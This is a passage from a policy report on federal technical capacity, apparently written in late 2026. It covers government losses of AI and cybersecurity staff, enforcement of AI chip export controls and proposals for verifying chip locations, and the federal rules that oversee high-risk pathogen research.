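None of these figures measures how many AI experts the government has lost or how many remain. Federal personnel records sort employees by occupation, and AI specialists have no separate occupation. OPM's *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* lets agencies classify AI work under several occupations, depending on the job.

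An agency can advertise for an "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Engineer", but OPM's *Job Titling Guidance in Alignment with Executive Order 14170* gives the official title as "IT Specialist, GS-2210". Cloud engineers and digital services designers share that title. Data scientists have their own occupation, but some are classified under other occupations. Executive Gov (2021) reported that classification depends on a person's subject expertise, so a statistician who mainly does data science may be a "Statistician (Data Scientist)".

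The count of 19,519 departures covers IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. It includes people who maintained office networks but leaves out mathematicians and biologists who tested AI models. An agency that lost its only machine-learning engineer and hired a network administrator would show no net change in technical staff.

Better records would help only if managers used them. OPM launched a dashboard in 2023 to give agencies a common view of the cybersecurity workforce, but GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found it largely unused at the agencies GAO examined. GAO has also found that the Defense Department cannot say who counts as an AI worker or which jobs need AI skills, according to FEDweek. In April 2026 OPM issued new standards for classifying IT jobs (Kupor 2026, *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*).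 These could make job titles more precise, but they apply only to the IT occupation.

### CISA cuts staff and then recruits

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security, had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, by June 2025 (Geller 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). GAO's department totals don't show this loss. The department as a whole shrank by only about 1% between December 2024 and January 2026, so other parts of it must have kept or added staff.

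Some of the people who left would be hard to replace, such as David Stern, who had been the driving force behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware. In August 2026, Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

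By then CISA was trying to rebuild, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people. In September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them start work, CISA will have replaced about a quarter of its losses.

The administration's fiscal year 2027 budget request proposed eliminating nearly 900 more CISA positions and cutting more than $700 million, even though the Homeland Security secretary had announced a plan to rebuild the agency within a year. Applicants could reasonably wonder whether a job there would last.

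### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years, aiming for 1,000 people in the first group. Partner technology companies have agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards and can put forward experienced engineers to serve as managers. OPM reviews applications centrally and offers candidates to agencies, so applicants do not have to apply to each agency separately.

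The program had received 6,000 applications by about February 2026, but getting people into jobs took much longer. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the later figures:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | OPM begins offering candidates to agencies |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 17, 2026 | About 500 at work |

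Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said in November that the program was "going really well", and OPM still expects to reach its goal. The number at work rose eightfold in about five months, which supports some optimism. Even so, 500 engineers equal less than 3% of the net loss of technology staff in 2025.

Recent graduates, however talented, cannot easily replace senior staff who know how an agency's systems fail. Frontier AI testing also needs some experienced researchers, though Tech Force recruits could write evaluation software and run tests under them. The 500 recruits work across many agencies, and the total does not show how many have work that involves overseeing AI.

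Tech Force has since expanded. NASA and the Pentagon have their own versions, NASA Force and War Force, and Kupor plans more for other departments. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told OPM to expand Tech Force hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. In August, OPM told agencies that their workforce plans for fiscal year 2027 must include specific strategies for hiring AI and other technology staff (Bordoloi 2026, *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring*).

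Much of OPM's current recruiting resembles earlier efforts. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, noted that the Biden administration also used technology recruiting programs, student job websites and shared postings for several agencies. The government lost more than a year of recruiting and much of its staff before returning to similar methods.

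### The dismissal of outside advisers

Advisory committees let the government consult experts who would not take a federal job. Members usually keep their university or company posts and give a few days a year, often without pay, so the salary ceiling hardly matters. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has dismissed hundreds of these volunteers since Trump returned to office.

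In 2025 the federal government dismissed advisers on technologies covered in this report. In January the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a major Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. In June the health secretary removed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines.

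The administration dismissed advisers while employees were also leaving, which weakened both outside and in-house expertise. Outside advice is most useful when an agency has few experts of its own. An administration can still have good reasons to replace advisers, since committees grow stale and members may have a stake in the programs they advise on.

### Why agencies lack technical staff

Low pay is the most common explanation for agencies' difficulty hiring and keeping technical staff, and for senior AI researchers it is probably the main one. It does not explain the losses of 2025, because federal salaries were already low when those employees took their jobs and did not suddenly fall. Thousands of people applied to the Tech Force, which shows that many early-career engineers will consider government work at federal rates.

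Slow hiring explains more of the trouble in 2026. The Tech Force had received 6,000 applications by February but had only ten people at work in May. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing people in takes a long time even when the Tech Force supplies candidates. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring for the program difficult. His employer, the General Services Administration, temporarily placed him on leave afterward. Some of the delay serves a purpose, since background checks protect secrets and veterans' preference is a deliberate benefit, but the long wait between selecting people and getting them to work is harder to defend.

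The best explanation for the departures is that federal jobs became less secure, since job security used to partly make up for lower pay. The share of federal employees with less than two years of experience fell from 16.2% to 10.3% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. The hiring freeze also contributed to this drop by reducing the number of new employees.

Asked whether the turmoil had hurt recruiting, Kupor told Nextgov/FCW "unequivocally no". Applications to the Tech Force partly support his claim, but *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) describes officials appealing to students in November to consider federal careers despite the cuts. Both accounts may be right, because the appeal of a two-year job that can lead to work at well-known technology companies depends much less on long-term security than the appeal of a career at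 CISA does.

Brookings lists limited career advancement among the known barriers to hiring and keeping technical staff, alongside slow hiring and low pay. In many agencies, engineers have to become managers to reach a higher grade, which takes good engineers away from engineering. Someone hired for a two-year term does not need a promotion, but the agency has to train a replacement every two years and never gets a senior specialist. Brookings supports fixed-term programs but also argues for more long-term technical jobs.

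There is less evidence of political screening. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, fears that the administration is preparing to replace nonpartisan experts with loyalists. OPM's 2025 hiring plan introduced an essay question about how applicants would advance the president's executive orders, though OPM later said that agencies would not reject people for leaving it blank. The administration has also removed job protections from thousands of employees who work on policy, and it removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI within days of hiring him. But no one has published data showing that the Tech Force selects engineers by their politics. Fear of political screening could still discourage applicants, especially for jobs that involve reporting unwelcome test results.

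Each explanation implies a different remedy. Higher pay would help the testing center recruit a few senior researchers, but it would not have kept the 1,000 people who left CISA. Faster hiring would help the Tech Force, but not an agency that planned to cut the same jobs a year later. For most agencies, a stable budget and a credible promise not to dismiss new staff would probably help the most, and neither requires Congress to change the pay scale.

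### People who come from industry and go back

When people from AI companies join the government, their knowledge is valuable and their loyalty is open to question.

Federal criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in a specific government matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An engineer who still owned OpenAI shares, for example, normally could not evaluate an OpenAI model without selling the shares or getting a waiver. Holdings of publicly traded stock are generally exempt up to $15,000, but shares in private companies are not exempt and are often hard to sell. Another law bars companies from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work, so AI companies cannot close the pay gap themselves.

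Under federal ethics rules, an employee who left a company within the past year should generally avoid specific matters in which that company is a party, if a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality. An ethics official can make an exception. The rule is sensible, but it is a burden for a small testing office. A recruit from a leading AI company may have to stay away from the models they know best for a year, which is half of a two-year term.

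Former federal employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter in which they were substantially involved while in government. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their former agency. These rules restrict contact with the government but generally do not stop a tester from joining the company whose model they tested or advising it behind the scenes.

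The Tech Force makes this gap more important because its partner companies have agreed to consider participants for jobs. The criminal law applies once an employee starts negotiating with a company, but a tester who hopes for an offer has a reason to evaluate that company leniently before then. Agencies could reduce the risk by keeping participants away from evaluations of likely employers, having a second person check their work, and publishing the results.

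## Export controls on AI chips and the agency that enforces them

Staff shortages also limit what the government can learn from its controls on AI chips. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it onto a disk, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Few companies can design or make these chips. A government that controls their sale can therefore find out who is buying them, how many, and where they are supposed to go, even if the buyer doesn't want to disclose it.

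The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, is supposed to keep sensitive dual-use technology away from adversaries while letting legitimate trade continue. Because its authority covers exports, it learns little about chips that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is being used for. The controls help the government watch AI projects abroad, mainly China's, much more than they help it watch OpenAI or Anthropic.

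### From a threshold to an investigation

BIS first has to define which chips need a license. In October 2022 it restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made a version of its A100 for China with slower connections, the A800. A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on a measure of processing power:

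total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which was the main threshold in the 2023 rule. BIS set a lower threshold for chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many smaller chips to get the same performance. Writing such rules takes engineers who can guess how companies will redesign their products.

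BIS judges applications to export chips above the threshold. The Defense, Energy and State Departments can each recommend approving or denying a license, and disagreements go to an interagency dispute process. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that these reviewers often lacked relevant information. BIS kept its reports on foreign buyers' reliability on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy could access. Reviewers sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, which would give them more information. Defense officials also said that, for seven licenses, BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS replied that it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven, and that the conditions it removed from the other five were redundant or did not apply.

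After approving an export, BIS may carry out an end-use check. An official visits the foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS also does some checks before granting a license. If something looks wrong, its special agents can investigate, and BIS can fine a company or work with prosecutors on a criminal case.

The license rules depend on what the administration wants to allow. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the government was still letting Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which are one generation behind its Blackwell chips, case by case. Enlarging BIS could improve enforcement of such a policy but would not settle whether the policy is wise.

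### Money, staff and end-use checks

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million in 2024, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). About half of the 2026 money went to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the enforcement figures in July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives the number of end-use checks.

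| | Latest figure | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million (fiscal year 2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million (fiscal year 2026) | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 (fiscal year 2026) | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |
| Positions in licensing and related work | 218 (fiscal year 2024) | 38 more than in 2026 |
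| End-use checks | Over 1,440, in 60 countries (fiscal year 2024) | – |

These staff cover all the goods that BIS controls, from firearms to satellite parts. GAO found that BIS processed 37,943 license applications in 2023, 53% more than in 2013. The unit that handles them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so the number of applications per position grew by about half.

Enforcement has grown faster, but its agents are still overloaded. In June 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), each field agent handled an average of 23 cases, while FBI and Homeland Security agents on similar work had 6 to 10. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and asked for 193 more agents, which would have reduced the average to about ten, the top of the other agencies' range, if the number of cases stayed the same. But Congress provided much less than BIS asked for, and enforcement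 gained 52 positions between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, compared with the 226 requested.

The number of officials abroad may have roughly doubled since June 2025, when BIS had 12 export control officers in ten cities, though Kessler's figure of 25 may include other kinds of staff. In 2025 the officers worked in places such as Dubai, Singapore and Taipei, but none was based in Malaysia or Indonesia.

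The 2027 request would pay for 290 more agents and 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Whether they do depends heavily on a few large settlements. BIS enforcement brought in less than $12 million in civil penalties and criminal fines in fiscal year 2024, on a budget of $86 million, but Kessler testified that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025. Fines are also a poor measure of the agents' value, because agents who stop a shipment to a Chinese military laboratory may collect nothing.

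Both chambers seem willing to pay for a large expansion. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* would give BIS the full $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give it $414 million. Neither bill had become law by December 8, and the government was running on a stopgap that expires on December 11 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which Representative Tom Cole offered on December 8, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. Stopgaps normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so BIS could be almost halfway through the fiscal year before it can start hiring for the expansion.

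### The Super Micro case

BIS has to track a large amount of controlled hardware, as one prosecution illustrates. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to send AI chips to China. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* puts the value at $2.5 billion, about 20 times BIS's enforcement budget for 2026. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. An official could count thousands of chips in one visit to a data center, but the owner could move them the next day.

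The chips allegedly traveled inside finished servers, and Kessler told Congress that the scheme ran through Southeast Asia. The first step on this route looks ordinary, because an American company is selling servers to a buyer in a country with many legitimate data centers, and the paperwork can be in order. The crime becomes visible only when the servers leave for China, beyond the reach of American customs officers. To detect it, BIS would need someone to visit the declared site after the servers had left, records showing that the buyer had nowhere to install so many machines, or a tip from someone involved.

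Kessler said his agents had helped obtain the indictment but did not explain how they had learned of the scheme. If the allegations are true, the scheme reached billions of dollars before prosecutors charged anyone. That suggests routine checks are a weak barrier, although investigators sometimes let a scheme continue while they collect evidence. The charges against a co-founder also raise doubts about relying on companies to report on themselves. BIS depends heavily on exporters to notice suspicious customers, and an exporter's compliance staff can do little if a senior colleague is helping the customer.

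### How a chip could report its location

The indictment helped the Chip Security Act, which had been before Congress since May 2025. The bill would make Commerce require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, a week after the indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

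Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a "security mechanism" could take several forms. The chips' owner could accept periodic audits or inventories. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad, such as a cloud provider, could certify that it still has them all. The chip could answer a "ping" from a trusted server at a known location. Commerce could also choose other methods.

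The ping method relies on the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light. In optical fiber they cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds to come back, the chip can be no more than about

distance = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometers

away. Suppose BIS has approved chips for a data center in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The reply should take a few milliseconds. If someone has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, it will take at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed one up. To fake the right location, the smuggler would have to extract the key or leave a working chip behind to answer.

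In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) reports that a version of this method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The method could run as software on existing hardware, so it might also cover some chips already sold.

A location check has gaps, though. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or its owner may have switched it off or put it on an isolated network. A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly show that they are in Malaysia.

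### What the manufacturers say

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, together with the H100 demonstration, his account makes the claim of infeasibility hard to believe. Making the method reliable across many thousands of chips would take more work than a demonstration.

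The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that attackers could use the new feature to break into the systems that run on the chips. This objection deserves more weight, because any added software can contain flaws and these chips run valuable systems in allied countries too. The seriousness of the risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a number and returns it gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts outside commands. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance.

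Some industry groups also fear losing foreign customers, who may not want American hardware that monitors them. Supporters expect foreign sales to grow, because BIS could approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia if it could tell whether the chips stayed there. Companies that make tracking technology sided with supporters in a June letter, but they would profit from the requirement. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether BIS loosens its licensing in return.

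Other critics think the bill is too weak. The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among the mechanisms, so it could require only audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the audits are "periodic" and need not be random. A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can bring in other machines or move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix this by ordering unannounced visits.

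### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

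The text of the defense bill came out on December 8 and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. A former National Security Council official told them that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The licensing requirement would, in principle, address the rental problem, but BIS would also have to police a new kind of transaction in which only data crosses a border.

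### Staff, data or verification

BIS's first need is more staff. Kessler testified that its officials already have "more cases and leads than they can handle", so new information would mostly add to the backlog. BIS needs engineers as well as agents, because someone has to determine whether a seized chip needed a license before prosecutors can charge anyone. In 2025 it had 33 technical staff for this work.

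The case for giving BIS many more staff is stronger than the case for any particular number. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and could not show how it had arrived at the numbers in its budget requests. Its last plan dates from 2016, and BIS stopped mentioning it in requests after fiscal year 2017. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of its 585 positions were vacant, so funding new positions will not by itself fill them quickly.

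Better data would help most where it is easy to obtain or comes from insiders. Giving reviewers at Defense, Energy and State the reports that BIS already has would improve licensing decisions without a new law. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a bill, passed unanimously by the Senate in May, to reward people who report illegal exports to BIS. An agent can learn more from an employee who saw the servers leave than from shipping records, but still needs time to follow up.

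In the longer run, location verification would probably add more than either, because BIS couldn't plausibly hire enough officers to keep revisiting every data center that holds American chips. BIS could check most chips cheaply by pinging them, and send people only where the responses are wrong or missing. Location verification is still unproven at scale, and BIS would need engineers to write the standard and officers abroad to investigate chips that don't respond. If Congress keeps the committee's one-year deadline and passes the defense bill this winter, BIS will have until about the end of 2027 to hire them.

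## Oversight of dangerous pathogen research

Federal oversight of pathogen research depends on which organism a laboratory uses and who pays for the work, so it has more gaps than export controls on chips, which apply to any American company that sells them abroad. Most concern is about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of this work is harmless, but a small part could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, and that pathogen could then escape by accident or be stolen.

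Scientists do the riskier experiments partly to learn which natural changes in a virus they should watch for. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that such work can endanger the public, but no such agreement on how far it has directly led to vaccines or treatments. GAO's earlier report, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), credited this type of research with the development of influenza vaccines.

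### Inspectors, funders and university committees

The Federal Select Agent Program has the firmest legal basis of the federal controls on pathogen research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run it under laws that apply to both public and private laboratories. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a pathogen or toxin on the program's list, such as Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria or ricin, must register. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit laboratories, sometimes unannounced, and the program can suspend or revoke a registration or refer a laboratory for fines.

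The Federal Select Agent Program must also approve a few kinds of experiment on listed agents in advance. It reports that in 2024 it received only two such requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

Agencies that fund research can refuse a grant or attach conditions to it. This gives the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, a lot of influence over universities but little over companies that don't seek its funding.

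Universities also have institutional biosafety committees, which NIH requires wherever it supports work with genetically engineered material. These committees review the risks of a project and the containment it needs. Since June 2025 they have had to post their meeting minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend their work to unmodified natural pathogens and would cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH took comments until October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

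### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined several older rules into one policy on dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. For certain experiments on listed agents, the university and the funding agency had to assess the risks. If an experiment might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, the agency's parent department also had to review it before it could be funded. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, universities and biosafety officers spent months asking NIH how to apply the wider rules.

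The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, a day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until September 2 to revise or replace the policy. It also called for new rules for DNA sellers and, by November 1, a strategy for research done without federal funding. Meanwhile, agencies had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which NIH did in June.

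The White House office approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) leaves privately funded research to an interagency working group, which will "explore" further action.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences":

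1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, or microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine;
3. helping the agent resist treatment or avoid detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
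7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Under the policy, agencies can still fund potentially dangerous research, but only after a single new federal review body has considered it. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

The review body was due by October 18, 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies until November 17 to issue detailed guidance, while another gives them until January 16, 2027. Universities also have until January 16 to set up their own review committees. The suspension will end once both the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH still had the flagged projects on hold in September 2026, about 15 months after suspending them.

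### One experiment's path through review

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants to know whether a newly discovered animal virus could adapt to infect people, and plans to apply for an NIH grant. The virus is not on the select agent list, so the Select Agent Program does not oversee the research.

Because changing a virus's hosts is one of the seven outcomes, the virologist must state in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous research. If it may be either, the virologist and a university review committee of at least five life scientists write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

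If NIH is considering funding the project, it checks the virologist's statement and asks for a full assessment. It also asks for a plan to change the experiment so that it will not produce a banned outcome. The federal review body receives both and should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if the case is urgent. NIH makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

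The experiment could escape this process if, for example, the virologist wrongly concluded that it raises no concern. NIH is supposed to catch such mistakes. The federal review body may also audit up to 25% of negative statements each year, but the policy does not require it to audit any.

A private foundation could also pay for the work. The university would then have to identify the project and report it to its main federal funder once a year, but it would not need federal approval. The government might learn of the experiment only after the virologist had finished it.

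If the virologist moved to a company with no federal funding, even the duty to report would disappear. The policy "strongly encouraged" such companies to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later. A company that never plans to apply has little to lose. The table shows how the checks depend on the organism and the source of money:

| Who pays | Organism on the select agent list | Organism not on the list |
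|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Select Agent Program, funding review and university committees | Funding review and university committees |
| Private funder, at a university with federal life sciences funding | Select Agent Program; the university reports risky work annually | The university reports risky work annually |
| Private funder, at a company without federal funding | Select Agent Program | No dedicated federal review |

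Researchers may design a new organism on a computer unless the project involves a country or institution of concern. Federal policy applies once a federally funded researcher proposes to build the organism. A White House group is supposed to monitor how AI is changing this design work. The main outside check on a private company that wants to build an unlisted organism may be the firm that sells it the DNA.

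Adding more organisms to the list would close only some of these gaps. GAO reported in 2023 that health officials had not listed SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because registration and inspections would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories responding to the pandemic. The law let them waive those requirements for at most 60 days. The program did list certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus. Hospitals are very unlikely to encounter these hybrids.

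### Vague definitions and heavy penalties

The 2026 policy replaces lists of organisms with a judgment about consequences. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal preparedness agency ASPR, calls this "a single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported stricter rules, said agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Both comments appeared in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

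The objection that the policy is vague is well founded. It covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing, and some that can only damage materials. Its definition of significant negative consequences, a "substantially negative outcome", is nearly circular, though it gives a few examples, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. Researchers must also consider "epistemic" risks, which the policy does not define.

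The policy does improve on the old rules in one respect, by giving experts a common standard for judging likelihood. In 2023 GAO criticized the Health Department for requiring extra review of work "reasonably anticipated" to enhance a dangerous pathogen without explaining how likely that had to be. The 2026 policy sets the threshold for potential danger at a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts will still disagree about borderline cases.

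Vague terms matter more because the penalties are severe. A researcher who fails to recognize and report unexpected dangerous results may lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The institution can face the same penalty. Universities must also agree that their compliance is "material" to federal payments, so a knowingly false statement could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. A cautious university may steer its staff away from useful work that the policy would allow, or flag so many harmless projects that the review body falls behind.

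The projects already on hold give some support to these fears. Of 40 that the government paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies. Drug-resistant strains of tuberculosis are a serious danger, but the disease is an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) argues that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy allows development of essential medical products and includes a footnote instructing reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to them. But basic research often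 has no identifiable product when a scientist applies for a grant.

A 90-day review is worthwhile for the most dangerous experiments, because researchers and universities gain the grants and publications while the public would suffer most of the harm if a pandemic virus escaped. It is a poor use of time for the many projects that could never cause an outbreak. The agencies could reduce this wasted time by publishing worked examples and quickly telling researchers whether a project needs review. The review body could also use its annual public reports to build a record of how it treats similar cases.

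### How much the overseers can handle

The Select Agent Program oversees a manageable number of laboratories. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections that year, an average of nearly one per organization, though some were inspected more than once. About 36% of the organizations were academic and 17% were commercial. Eight had laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment.

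The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, according to a later summary by the program. Seven were for inspections in 2024, and 12 inspections from December 2025 were still awaiting reports. This implies about 169 inspections in 2025, roughly 14% fewer than the year before. The government shutdown limited the program's operations for 43 days, or 12% of the year, which could explain most of the drop. The program sent 88% of its reports within its target of 30 business days, down from 100% in each of the previous three years.

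The program's safety record looks good. Since 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. In 2024 it received no reports of theft and nine of losses, eight of which it attributed to poor record-keeping. It also received 273 reports of releases, none of which caused an illness. Releases include needlesticks and spills as well as escapes from containment.

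Most of these releases happened outside the laboratories that the program inspects. Unregistered organizations, such as clinical laboratories that may not know what is in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the 273. Their releases accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterward. More inspections of registered laboratories would do little to prevent these accidents.

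Funding review has less of a track record. For its 2023 report, GAO examined the two awards for research to enhance potential pandemic pathogens that had gone through special review at the Department of Health and Human Services. The new system will involve far more paperwork because every applicant for federal life sciences funding must make a statement about risk. If agencies received 20,000 negative statements in a year, auditing 25% of them would mean 5,000 checks. The policy provides no money or staff for this.

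The Health Department is taking on this work after losing many employees in the government-wide cuts. In March 2025 it announced plans to shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 full-time staff, including cuts of about 1,200 jobs at NIH and 2,400 at the CDC. These totals cover far more than pathogen oversight, so they do not show how many reviewers or inspectors left. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the administration as reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts because of fears that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack.

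The public also can't easily judge how well the reviews work. GAO found in January 2026 that the Department of Health and Human Services told other federal officials how many higher-risk projects it supported and how it reduced the risks, but did not share this information more widely. GAO recommended that the department publish more. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work toward transparency.

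### Proposals for a single agency

GAO has repeatedly called for one federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government and measure the total risk from dangerous pathogen research, including private work. By December 2025, the government had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made over the past decade on the safety and security of pathogen research, but not this one. Bills introduced in the House and Senate in March 2025 would create an independent board with the power to approve or reject federal funding for high-risk research. The most ambitious proposal is an independent regulator that would take over the Select Agent Program and funding reviews, and also oversee private laboratories.

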